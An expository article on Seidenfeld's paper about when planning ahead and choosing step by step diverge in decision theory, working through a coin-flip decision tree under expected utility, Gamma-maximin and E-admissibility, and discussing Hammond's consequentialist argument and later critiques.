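# Teddy Seidenfeld's "When Normal and Extensive Form Decisions Differ"

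## The paper's question: choosing a plan or choosing step by step

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. The rule is easiest to state for a single choice, but many decisions come in sequence. For example, a patient takes a test, learns the result and then picks a treatment. She could decide before the test what she will do after each possible result, which makes the problem a single choice among complete plans. Or she could take the test and decide on a treatment once she knows the result.

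Teddy Seidenfeld's "When Normal and Extensive Form Decisions Differ" is about whether choosing a plan and choosing step by step are equivalent. He presented it at the Ninth International Congress of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science in Uppsala in August 1991. It appeared in 1994, on pages 451–463 of the proceedings, which Dag Prawitz, Brian Skyrms and Dag Westerståhl edited. Seidenfeld is Herbert A. Simon University Professor of Philosophy and Statistics at Carnegie Mellon University. His CMU staff profile, *Teddy Seidenfeld*, describes work on the shared foundations of the two subjects, much of it on problems with several decision makers.

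"When Normal and Extensive Form Decisions Differ" criticizes what its abstract on PhilPeople calls the "traditional" view of normative decision theory, on which a problem with several choices over time reduces to a problem with only one. Seidenfeld takes his statement of this view from chapter 2, on utility theory, of R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Luce and Raiffa called their book "the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades". Seidenfeld writes that the reduction has critics "both from inside and outside expected utility theory", so one can doubt it without rejecting expected utility. His purpose is to join these critics.

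The argument for the reduction assumes that the agent can choose any complete plan at the start. Whatever an agent does in a sequential problem matches some complete plan, and an observer who watches the moves cannot tell whether the agent fixed them all beforehand or decided on each one when it came up. A list of all the plans therefore seems to leave nothing out, and choosing from it seems to be the same problem without the waiting. The assumption may fail, however, because a plan can describe a possible course of events that the agent cannot bring about by deciding on it at the start.

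The reduction has lost support since 1957. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* attributes it to "early decision theorists" and says the view "now has few adherents", though Peter Hammond published an influential defence of something close to it in 1988.

### Two treatments of one tree

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with a payoff at the end of each path. This small tree is close to an example in Seidenfeld (2007), *Decision Theories for Some IPs*, a conference tutorial on imprecise probabilities. The agent first chooses between taking a payoff of 0, which ends the problem, and continuing. If she continues, someone flips a fair coin.

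- After heads she chooses between f, which pays 1 if some event E occurs and 0 otherwise, and h, which pays 0.4 for sure.
- After tails she chooses between g, which pays 1 if E fails to occur and 0 otherwise, and the same sure 0.4.

The payoffs are utilities, so we don't need to ask how much she likes money. E can be anything she is unsure about, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, as long as the coin has no bearing on it.

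A plan, or strategy, specifies what to choose at every choice point that might be reached. Taking 0 is one plan. If the agent continues, there are two possible choice points with two options each, which gives four more plans: (f, g), (f, h), (h, g) and (h, h), where the first letter is the choice after heads and the second is the choice after tails. In the normal form of the problem, the agent chooses once, at the start, among all five plans. Seidenfeld describes it as the setting in which the decision maker "can commit, in advance, to all contingency planning". In the extensive form, the agent makes each choice when she reaches it, so she need not decide between g and h unless the coin has landed tails.

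Older definitions did not separate the extensive form from backward induction, one way of solving it. In backward induction, the agent settles the last choices first, replaces each with the value of its best option, and works back to the start. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, trace that usage to Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and abandon it because some theories of choice do not supply the value that the method needs. They keep the question of timing, whether the agent specifies all her actions in advance or each one locally.

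They also point out that the two forms can differ in what they can express, whatever the agent prefers. Suppose that a theory of choice approves exactly two plans in the coin tree, (f, h) and (h, g). The normal form can express this answer, but the extensive form can't, because it gives separate instructions for each moment and so can't link the choice after heads to the choice after tails. To allow both plans, it has to allow f and h after heads, and g and h after tails. An agent free to pick either option at each point may well end up with (f, g) or (h, h), which the theory rejects.

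### The tree for an expected utility maximizer

Suppose that the agent's probability for E is 0.7. The coin has no bearing on E, so she has the same probability after seeing how it lands. In the normal form she works out every plan over the four combinations of coin and event:

| Plan | Heads, E (0.35) | Heads, not E (0.15) | Tails, E (0.35) | Tails, not E (0.15) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
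| (f, g) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (h, h) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| (f, h) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| (h, g) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| take 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is (f, h). In the extensive form, she reasons by backward induction. After heads, f is worth 0.7 and h is worth 0.4, so she will take f. After tails, g is worth 0.3 and h is worth 0.4, so she will take h. Continuing is therefore worth half of 0.7 plus half of 0.4, which is again 0.55. This is more than 0, so she continues, and her choice at each point matches the best plan.

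The two forms agree for any probability of E, not just 0.7. Let p be that probability. After heads, f beats h when p is above 0.4; after tails, g beats h when p is below 0.6. So in either form, the agent follows (f, h) when p is above 0.6, (h, g) when p is below 0.4, and (f, g) in between. An agent with one probability for E never chooses h, the sure 0.4, after both results, because that would require p to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. The plan (f, g) is also worth p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 for every p, which is more than the 0.4 from (h, h). An agent who works with a set of probabilities, however, may choose h after both results.

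Nor does the agreement depend on this tree. For an expected utility maximizer the value of a plan is a weighted sum over the branches of a chance event:

EU(plan) = P(branch 1) × EU(what the plan does in branch 1) + P(branch 2) × EU(what the plan does in branch 2) + …

Each term depends only on what the plan prescribes inside its own branch, so the agent can maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. To do that, she picks the best continuation inside each branch, which is also what she would do on arriving there. In a tree with successive chance events, the same reasoning applies at each one, from the last back to the first.

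The reasoning has three conditions. The first concerns branches of probability zero. A plan can prescribe a foolish choice on such a branch without lowering its total value, so the plan can be acceptable in the normal form even though step-by-step choice would rule it out. The second is that the agent's later probabilities must be the ones she used, branch by branch, to value the plan. The third is that her choices must not alter the probabilities of the events. Seidenfeld makes this last assumption explicit and reminds the reader how much depends on it. Suppose one act pays 3 in the first state of the world and 1 in the second, while another pays 4 in the first and 2 in the second. The second act pays more in either state. But if choosing the first act makes the first state almost certain, and choosing the second act makes the second state almost certain, the agent is choosing between about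 3 and about 2, so the first act is better.

### Committing and predicting

In the example the agent follows the plan she would have picked, so it makes no difference whether she can bind herself to it. For other agents it makes a large difference. An agent who can commit chooses a plan at the start, and the later steps follow automatically. An agent who can't commit has to treat her own later choices as facts to predict. A *sophisticated* chooser, as described in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), does this by backward induction. She predicts what she will prefer at the last choice points, then what she will choose at the points before them, given that prediction, and so on back to the present. At each point she takes what she most prefers among the prospects still open to her.

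A change of taste shows the gap most clearly. Suppose the probability of E is still 0.7, and the agent knows that seeing tails will put her in a reckless mood, in which she will take g over the sure 0.4. Her present preferences count that choice as a mistake. If she can commit, she picks (f, h) and expects 0.55. If she can only predict her later choice, she must value continuing at 0.50, since she will actually follow (f, g). If the payoff for stopping at once rises from 0 to 0.52, the committed agent continues and the sophisticated agent, who can only predict, stops, even though both have the same tree, the same list of plans and, at the start, the same tastes. Nothing physically prevents the sophisticated agent from following (f, h), but she cannot ensure that she will by deciding on it now.

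Changing tastes are an easy case because most people will agree that something has gone wrong with an agent who foresees her own mistakes. The case is harder when the agent's attitudes stay fixed but the plan that looks best at the start still includes a step she will not want to take. According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Seidenfeld's 1988 and 1994 papers together imply that such agents do act as their critics predict, but are not irrational, because the better course was never available to them. In 1990, Edward McClennen granted that this conduct would be irrational but denied that the agents have to engage in it.

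### Ordering and Independence

Whether an agent with fixed attitudes can fall into this position depends on which axioms of expected utility theory her preferences satisfy. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* lists completeness, transitivity, continuity and Independence as the standard ones. Completeness and transitivity together make up Ordering, and Ordering and Independence are the axioms that matter here.

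**Ordering** is the axiom that all options can be placed in one complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed. Transitivity means that someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car must prefer the train to the car. Completeness means that, for every pair of options, she must prefer one or be indifferent between them. A person who cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and still cannot when the law firm offers a slightly higher salary, violates Ordering. She is not indifferent between the two careers, because if she were, the higher salary would make her prefer law.

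**Independence** is the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee must prefer a coin flip between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice. In symbols, for options A, B and C and any probability α above 0, A is at least as good as B exactly when αA + (1 − α)C is at least as good as αB + (1 − α)C. The rationale is that C is part of both mixtures, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

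Independence is one of a family of conditions that *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* calls separability. Under these conditions, what an option offers in one set of circumstances contributes to its value regardless of what it offers in the others. For example, if a commuter prefers the train to cycling when it rains and finds the two equally good when it is dry, she should take the train when she does not know whether it will rain.

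In the coin tree, Ordering ensures that the agent has a best option, or a tie for best, when she reaches a choice point, so backward induction can replace the choice point with that option. Independence makes her ranking of plans agree with her ranking of options. Seen from the start, the plan (f, h) is an even mixture of f and h, while (h, h) is an even mixture of h and h, so the two plans differ only in what happens after heads. By Independence, she prefers (f, h) to (h, h) exactly when she prefers f to h, which is the comparison she will face if the coin lands heads. Without Independence, she could rank the plans one way and the options the other way, even if her tastes and her information about E stayed the same. Without Ordering, she may reach the choice point with no ranking of f and h. In some trees, agents who violate either axiom will still do step by step what they would have planned,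 but the proof that they must do so in every tree fails.

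## How the two forms come apart

The agreement between planning and choosing step by step depends on the agent having one probability for each event, which people often cannot supply. Someone may think rain tomorrow is neither very likely nor very unlikely, and have no grounds for saying 0.5 rather than 0.6. Many decision theorists describe this state with the set of probability functions that the agent has not ruled out. In an example from Seidenfeld's 2007 tutorial, such an agent chooses differently when she plans ahead than when she decides step by step.

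### Sets of probabilities and rules for using them

In the coin tree, suppose the agent's set contains every probability for E from 0.25 to 0.75. The coin is still fair and independent of E. The expected utility of the bet f, which pays 1 if E occurs, now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 across the set. She might pay up to 0.25 to buy f and refuse to sell it for less than 0.75. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

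A range like this can arise even when an agent's stated judgments are all exact. In his 2007 tutorial, Seidenfeld gives the example of someone who rolls an ordinary die and judges four events as if the die were fair: a one (1/6), a three or a six (1/3), a one, two or three (1/2), and a one, two or four (1/2). These judgments allow a four and a six each to have any probability from 0 to 1/3. But they fix the probability of "a four or a six" at exactly 1/3, because any increase in one probability requires an equal decrease in the other. So an event can have an exact probability even though its parts do not, and the coin tree depends on the same fact.

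*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. Under each rule, an agent rejects an option if another has higher expected utility for every probability in the set. If the set contains only one probability, each rule reduces to maximizing expected utility. The rules differ in which options they allow when the options' ranking depends on which probability is used.

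**Γ-maximin** ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities and picks the highest. Γ stands for the set. **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi formulated, takes its E from "expectation." It permits an option if, for at least one probability in the set, no available option has higher expected utility.

One can picture the set of probabilities as a committee in which each member holds one of them. Under Γ-maximin, the committee values each option at the lowest figure any member gives it, and the member who gives the lowest figure can differ between options. Under E-admissibility, the committee may take any option that at least one member would choose. Schervish and colleagues find a precursor of E-admissibility in Leonard Savage's work on group decisions.

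### The coin tree under Γ-maximin

The range from 0.25 to 0.75, like the bets, comes from the 2007 tutorial. With p as the probability of E, the five plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (f, g) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (f, h) | 0.20 + 0.50p | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| (h, g) | 0.70 − 0.50p | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.25 to 0.4 |
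| (h, h) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | never |
| take 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

In the normal form, a Γ-maximin agent compares the lowest values and chooses (f, g), which is a hedge. The coin gives her equal chances of holding the bet on E and the bet against it, so she has a 0.5 chance of being paid however likely E is.

In the extensive form, she waits for the coin to land. If it lands heads, she chooses between f, which may be worth as little as 0.25, and the sure 0.4, so she takes the 0.4. If it lands tails, she chooses between g and the sure 0.4. She takes the 0.4 again, because E may have a probability of 0.75, so g could also be worth as little as 0.25. She can foresee both choices at the start, so she values continuing at 0.4. That is more than 0, so she continues and ends up with (h, h).

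This result is worse by her own standards, because the plan (f, g) has an expected payoff 0.10 higher than (h, h) under every probability in her set. She can therefore tell that (f, g) is better without settling how likely E is. She does not do worse in every outcome, though, since (h, h) always pays 0.4 and (f, g) pays nothing half the time.

The first choice can change too. If stopping at once is worth 0.45 instead of 0, an agent who can commit to a plan still continues, because (f, g) is worth 0.50. An agent who can only predict her later choices stops, because continuing is worth only 0.40 to her. The reckless agent who takes g against her present judgment behaves similarly, but here the agent's tastes never change and she learns nothing about E.

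### Dilation

The two forms differ because of dilation, in which an event's range of probabilities widens whatever the result of an observation. Here the event is "(f, g) pays", not E. Before the flip, its probability is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. After heads, the plan pays only if E occurs, so the probability is p; after tails, it pays only if E does not occur, so the probability is 1 − p. Either result widens the probability from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.25 to 0.75.

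This looks odd, because the agent knows in advance that she will be less certain however the coin lands. An agent with one probability can't be in this position. If her p is 0.7, her probability that (f, g) pays goes to 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails, and these average to the 0.5 she started with. The same holds for each probability in the set. But the set as a whole spreads out to the same range after either result, because the probabilities that go up after heads go down after tails.

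Seidenfeld studied dilation with the statistician Larry Wasserman. In dilation, as CMU's profile of Seidenfeld describes it, an experiment is certain to increase experts' disagreement about an event, although they all update on the same result by Bayes's rule. In the coin tree, suppose one expert gives E a probability of 0.25 and another gives it 0.75. Before the flip, they agree that (f, g) has a 0.5 chance of paying, but they also know that their probabilities will differ by 0.5 once they see the coin.

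For a Γ-maximin agent, dilation breaks the link between the value of a plan and the values of its parts. An expected utility maximizer can add up the branches one at a time. Here the two calculations come out differently:

Lowest value of the plan (f, g): min over p of [½p + ½(1 − p)] = 0.50

Average of the lowest values of f and g: ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25

The first calculation uses the same value of p for both branches, so a low value for f comes with a high value for g. In the second, the agent assesses f as if p were 0.25 and g as if p were 0.75. No single value of p is consistent with both assessments, but she never has to make them together because she sees only one side of the coin.

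Dilation leads the agent to choose (h, h), the sure 0.4 after both results, only if the set reaches below 0.4 and above 0.6. If the set ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, seeing the coin would still widen the exact 0.5 into a range, but f and g would each be worth at least 0.45, so she would follow (f, g) in both forms.

The tutorial describes its example as "in the spirit of Ellsberg's Paradox", in which people prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. The coin turns two bets with unknown chances into one with a known chance, but once the agent sees how it landed, she again faces a bet with an unknown chance. If she dislikes unknown chances, she therefore has a reason to value the coin only until she sees the result.

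Her choices also violate Independence. She values h at 0.40 and g at 0.25, so by Independence she should prefer an even mixture of f and h to an even mixture of f and g. Those mixtures are the plans (f, h) and (f, g), but she values the first at 0.325 and the second at 0.50. She still satisfies Ordering, because she gives every option one number and ranks options by it.

### The coin tree under E-admissibility

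E-admissibility also gives different results in the two forms, but the difference is smaller. In the normal form it permits (f, g), (f, h) and (h, g), each of which is best for some probability in the set. It excludes (h, h), which is never best.

In the extensive form, an agent who sees heads chooses between f and h. She may take either, because f is best for probabilities of at least 0.4 and h is best for probabilities of at most 0.4. If she sees tails, she may take g or h, because g is best up to 0.6 and h is best from 0.6 upwards. She can therefore choose h after both results and end up with (h, h), the one continuation that she would have rejected as a plan. Her choice of h is justified by a probability of at most 0.4 after heads and at least 0.6 after tails.

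Huntley and Troffaes described this limitation. To allow all three acceptable plans, the rule has to permit both options at both choice points, which also allows the unacceptable plan (h, h).

Whether an option is permissible can also depend on which other options are available. Schervish and colleagues consider a single choice among f, g and h, with the same range for E. Under Γ-maximin, the agent takes h. Under E-admissibility, h is the only option she may not take, because for every probability in the set either f or g is worth at least 0.5. If g is removed, h becomes permissible, because f is no better than h when p is below 0.4. In the coin tree, g is unavailable after heads and f is unavailable after tails, so the agent never has both of the options that together rule out h.

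No fixed ranking of f, g and h can reproduce this pattern, so an agent who follows E-admissibility gives up Ordering. But she keeps a form of Independence. Schervish and colleagues show that if neither of two options is E-admissible, mixing them does not produce an E-admissible option. This is because, for any given probability, a mixture is worth no more than the better of the two options.

The same paper discusses a third rule, Maximality, which permits any option unless another is better for every probability in the set. It leads to the same result in the coin tree. When the choice is among whole plans, Maximality excludes (h, h), because (f, g) is better by 0.10 for every one of those probabilities. But when the choice comes after the coin toss, it permits h after both heads and tails.

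Seidenfeld's tutorial gives the agent only three options in the normal form: 0, h and a mixed option m, which is f if the coin lands heads and g if it lands tails. He writes that all decision rules select m, with a question mark after "all". In the sequential version, many of these rules lead to h. Listing all five plans weakens the contrast a little for E-admissibility, because (f, h) and (h, g) are then permissible alongside m. But the plan of choosing h after both results is unacceptable on either list.

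The two rules also differ in whether they require the agent to depart from the plan. A Γ-maximin agent who chooses step by step must take h after either heads or tails. An agent who follows E-admissibility may take h, but she may also follow the plan by choosing f after heads and g after tails. Whether she does better than the Γ-maximin agent therefore depends on how she chooses among permissible options.

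### Paying to avoid free information

An expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by looking at free information before she chooses. She can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, and she will do something else only if the information has made another option better. This argument fails for a Γ-maximin agent, because she may foresee that she will not ignore the information.

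Seidenfeld compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility in *A Contrast Between Two Decision Rules for Use with (Convex) Sets of Probabilities* (2002). The bets from the coin tree are enough to show how the two rules differ on this point.

Suppose that every bet costs 0.40. The agent can buy the mixed bet m before the flip, which is worth 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Or she can accept a payment of 0.05, watch the coin land, and then buy f, g or nothing. If she could commit, she would accept the payment and plan to buy f after heads and g after tails, for a total of 0.15. But after seeing the coin, she buys nothing and keeps the 0.05, because each bet may then be worth as little as 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15. This assumes she has no second coin to toss between f and g, which would restore the hedge. Knowing what she would do, she buys m at once and turns down both the information and the payment. She would look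 at the coin first only if the payment were more than 0.10.

She does better with E-admissibility. It requires her to buy one of the two bets after the flip, because for any probability in the set at least one of them is worth 0.50 or more and costs only 0.40. She may not know which bet she will buy, but if p is 0.5, both are worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.15 either way. Waiting is therefore better than buying m for at least one probability in her set, so E-admissibility permits it. If she expects to buy f after heads and g after tails, waiting is worth 0.15 for every probability and is the only choice the rule permits.

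That advantage can disappear if the options change. Suppose that after the flip the seller offers only the bet that m would have become, which is f after heads and g after tails. The agent may now buy nothing after either result, because p could be below 0.4 after heads or above 0.6 after tails. She needs another way to decide, and Levi's own theory has one. According to Schervish and colleagues, E-admissibility is only the theory's first test, and later considerations, such as how secure an option is, can decide among the options that pass it.

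Γ-maximin is an obvious candidate for this second test, but here it brings back the original problem. If the agent uses it to choose among E-admissible options, she buys nothing after either heads or tails. Waiting is then worth 0.05 for every probability in her set, while buying m now is worth 0.10, so she can no longer choose to wait. She gives up 0.05 to avoid free information, just as the Γ-maximin agent did.

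The agent can avoid the problem by settling ties with the least informative probability in her set, which here is 0.5, because it makes E and its failure equally likely. She then values f at 0.50 after heads and g at 0.50 after tails, and buys each for 0.40. Waiting is then worth 0.15, so she takes the information. This works because she uses the same probability after both results. Her later choices therefore maximize expected utility by that probability, and an agent who maximizes expected utility loses nothing by taking the information.

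This is easy with the coin, because the flip has no bearing on E and the least informative probability is 0.5 before and after it. Evidence about E could upset the arrangement. Suppose the agent sees evidence that is three times as likely if E is true as if E is false. Updating moves her range from 0.25–0.75 to 0.5–0.9, and the least informative probability is still 0.5. But this 0.5 was 0.25 before the update, and the 0.5 she used before is now 0.75. If she always uses the least informative probability in her current range, she may again rely on different starting probabilities after different results, and then she loses the guarantee that free information is worth having.

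## What the difference does to arguments for expected utility

Someone who violates Ordering or Independence in a single choice makes no obvious mistake, and she can reply that those are her preferences. Defenders of expected utility have therefore turned to decision trees, where a violation can lead an agent to undo her own plan or take a loss she could foresee. But if such an argument assumes that decision trees reduce to normal form, it cannot persuade anyone who rejects that reduction.

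### Hammond's three premises

A well-known argument of this kind comes from the economist Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He starts from behaviour and derives preferences from it. A behaviour rule marks one or more options as acceptable at each choice point of a tree. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics* (1997), sets out three premises about such a rule:

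- The rule covers every finite decision tree with consequences from a given domain.
- What the rule accepts at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead (consistency).
- If the plans in two trees offer the same set of consequences, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both (consequentialism).

Consistency is a weak requirement, which Hammond calls "almost a tautology". It requires only that a person choose the same way at a later point in a decision tree as he would in a separate tree that began at that point, whatever he had planned. A teenager who takes up smoking, intending to quit in a few years, may by then be too addicted to want to. He still satisfies consistency, because he would make the same choice if the later decision were his whole problem.

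To get Ordering, Hammond counts a as at least as good as b if the rule accepts a when a and b are the only options. This ranking is complete because the rule always accepts something, but Hammond must still show that it is transitive. The person who cannot rank law against music, even when the law firm raises its offer slightly, has a ranking that is not transitive. She accepts either career in both comparisons, but she always takes the better-paid law job over the worse-paid one. If she is offered all three jobs at once, she turns down the worse-paid law job. Suppose instead that she first chooses whether to take the better-paid law job and, if she declines, chooses between music and the worse-paid one. She may decline for the sake of music. By consistency she may then take the worse-paid law job, since she accepts it when music is the only alternative. The same three jobs can therefore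 lead to different results depending on how they are offered, which consequentialism forbids.

To argue for Independence, Hammond uses a tree in which the agent has probability α of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise receives C. By consistency, she accepts A at the choice point exactly when she would accept it in a plain choice between A and B. By consequentialism, the tree must lead to the same result as a single choice between two mixtures, one of A and C and the other of B and C. Her ranking of the mixtures must therefore match her ranking of A and B, as Independence requires.

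Every branch of the tree must have positive probability. If α were 0, both mixtures would be C, and the agent would have to be indifferent between any A and any B.

These premises do not yet give expected utility. Suppose an agent always takes the option with the better chance of survival and considers money only to break ties. She satisfies Ordering and Independence, but no utility function represents her choices. Hammond excludes her with a continuity premise: if an option stays acceptable as the probabilities in a tree approach some positive values, it must still be acceptable when they reach them. She violates this premise because she turns down a million dollars for any extra chance of survival, however small, but takes the money when the extra chance is zero.

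When the probabilities are not given, as with E in the coin tree, the three premises give a counterpart of Independence that Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result whenever an event does not occur, the agent must rank them by what they offer if it does. This is not enough to give her a probability for the event. Hammond describes an agent who satisfies the premises and ranks three prizes a, b and c in that order. She wants the better prize in state 1 when the prizes are a and b, but in state 2 when they are b and c. Her choices therefore do not show which state she thinks is more likely. To get a single probability function, Hammond adds assumptions, including one that makes it irrelevant whether a lottery with known chances comes before or after the uncertain event.

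### The reduction inside the third premise

The normal form of a tree offers the same consequences as the tree itself, so by consequentialism it must lead to the same result. Hammond's third premise therefore contains the reduction to normal form. Edward McClennen made this point in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He quotes Hammond's statement that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

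Suppose the coin tree is changed so that a Γ-maximin agent gets g automatically after tails and chooses between f and h only after heads. After heads she takes h, as she would if f and h had been her only options from the start, so she satisfies consistency. But if she chooses a plan before the flip, she picks f, because f and g together form a hedge. She therefore violates consequentialism and no other premise of Hammond's proof. The proof is valid, but a critic who thinks that normal and extensive forms can rationally differ already rejects consequentialism.

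Hammond gives reasons for the premise. Most normative theories of choice address which of a set of options to choose, whatever the order of the decisions. He also likens the premise to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's view that it makes no difference to a game whether players move in turn or each give an umpire a complete strategy to carry out. Finally, he raises a difficulty for agents without a complete ranking. The job-seeker can avoid the worse-paid law job only by remembering that she declined a better-paid one. But if declined options matter, then options she declined before the tree began may matter too, and the tree may not describe her whole problem.

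The point about memory is fair, and it comes up again below for agents who stick to their plans. The comparison with the umpire helps Hammond less, because an umpire who carries out a strategy is a commitment device, which an agent who chooses step by step doesn't have.

Levi's *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (online 2012) examines what the agent in Hammond's argument is choosing between. In Levi's example, she first chooses between A and B. A leads to a choice between 1 and 2, and B to a choice between 3 and 4, so she has only two options at the first stage. The sure consequence of A is that she will have to choose again, and its value to her depends on what she expects to do then. She can value A entirely by its consequences without treating 1 as something she can choose now. So Hammond's "almost unquestioned" starting idea, that acts have value through their consequences, is weaker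 than his third premise.

Hammond later conceded, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* (1996), that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He thinks they show that critics should explain how to choose in decision trees as well as in one-shot problems. Backward induction by a sophisticated chooser is one such explanation.

Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) replaces consequentialism with a premise about regret. Hammond borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond requires that an agent's behaviour in every tree make sense as avoiding such foreseeable mistakes, and he again derives Ordering, Independence and the sure-thing principle. This will probably not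 persuade a critic of the reduction. The Γ-maximin agent who ends up with (h, h) has reason to regret not following (f, g) only if (f, g) was available to her, which the critic disputes.

Whether someone is a consequentialist also depends on what counts as a consequence. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Andrés Perea (2025) imagines someone who walks out of an argument with a friend, Barbara. He will slam the door if he thinks she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and leave calmly otherwise. He is not a consequentialist if consequences include only what actually happens, because she never shouts, but he may be one if they also include what she would have done. Perea follows Hammond in letting consequences include whatever the agent cares about. But this makes the consequentialist premise easier to satisfy, because two trees offer the same consequences less often when consequences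 include more about the rest of the tree.

Perea separates two versions of the idea for games with several players. In the weaker version, a player ranks two strategies only by the probabilities they give to each consequence. In the stronger version, which game theorists assume when they write a utility at the end of each path, the player ranks strategies by expected utility, using a utility function on consequences. The stronger version implies the weaker, but Perea gives a three-player game, with imperfectly observed moves, where a player satisfies only the weaker. The two versions coincide for a player whose preferences have an expected utility representation and who has no weakly dominated strategy, provided that the player has only two strategies, that everyone observes all past moves, or that there are only two players and neither forgets what they did or learned. Both versions are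 about rankings of whole strategies, so neither settles whether a player will carry out the strategy he prefers.

### Which rules make the two forms agree

In 2011, Huntley and Troffaes asked which rules of choice make the normal and extensive forms agree, without assuming that the agent has probabilities or utilities. Their main condition, *subtree perfectness*, requires the solution of any part of a tree to be the same whether or not that part belongs to a larger tree. For example, a diner who plans to decline scones and then choose ice cream over cake should also choose ice cream if scones were never on offer.

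They proved that if a rule for choosing among plans is subtree perfect, some step-by-step solution permits exactly the same plans. They also proved that a rule is subtree perfect exactly when it meets three requirements. It must rank all options completely and transitively, with ties allowed, satisfy a form of Independence, and treat two options alike, given an event, if they have the same results throughout that event. The third requirement is a technicality, so together they are close to Ordering and Independence.

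This gives defenders of the axioms a reason to want a complete ranking, and such a reason is hard to find in single choices. But it does not force anyone to accept a complete ranking. Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, show that keeping choices in a subtree independent of the larger tree requires giving up either the normal form as a way of solving trees or every rule that lacks a complete ranking. Critics of the reduction can give up the normal form.

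Backward induction needs less. In Huntley and Troffaes's version, the agent keeps every option that her rule accepts at the last choice points, combines the survivors into longer plans and applies the rule again at each earlier step. Their 2009 paper also compares the common rules for sets of probabilities:

| Rule | Complete ranking | Form of Independence | Backward induction finds the acceptable plans |
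|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | no | yes | yes |
| Maximality | no | yes | yes |
| Γ-maximin | yes | no | no |
| Interval dominance | no | no | no |

Under interval dominance, an agent rejects an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some other option. The agent chooses a sure 0.1 over a sure 0. But if the agent mixes each of them equally with the bet f, the ranges of expected utility for the two mixtures overlap, and the agent rejects neither.

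The coin tree shows why E-admissibility passes the last test and Γ-maximin fails it. Under E-admissibility, the agent keeps f and h after heads, and g and h after tails. She combines these into four plans, applies the rule to them and drops (h, h), which leaves the same three plans as in the normal form. Under Γ-maximin, she first drops f and g, so she never considers the hedge (f, g).

However, this success concerns only the calculation of solutions. An agent who uses E-admissibility and takes any acceptable option at each choice point can still end up with (h, h), because she never applies the rule to the combination of choices. Huntley and Troffaes themselves say it is unclear whether backward induction has "any justification beyond practicality".

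### The sequential dominance argument

In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Johan Gustafsson (2020) also uses Hammond's tree for Independence, in a more direct argument. He assumes that, at any point she might reach, a rational agent never follows a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan available there. The Γ-maximin agent cannot comply in the changed coin tree, where tails gives g automatically. Before the flip she prefers the plan with f, but after heads she prefers h, so whichever she takes, she acts against one of these preferences. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality, so her preferences must be irrational.

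Gustafsson's principle applies to the choice after heads and also to whole plans before the flip, when the agent has nothing to decide. He counts a plan as available if she can intentionally follow it, even if she has no way to bind herself to it. To the objection that she makes no choice before the flip, he replies that plans cover upcoming choices too, and that one could add an earlier choice to the tree. Neither reply settles the matter for a sophisticated chooser, who would value going on by what she expects to do after heads. So although Gustafsson does not assume outright that the two forms are equivalent, his argument uses the part of the reduction that critics reject, which is that the agent's initial ranking of plans has authority over her even when she cannot commit.

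Gustafsson's own main finding is that the support for Independence depends on which version of Independence is meant. The argument just given supports only a weak version, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, she must not prefer a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. That version does not rule out the preferences in Maurice Allais's problem. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

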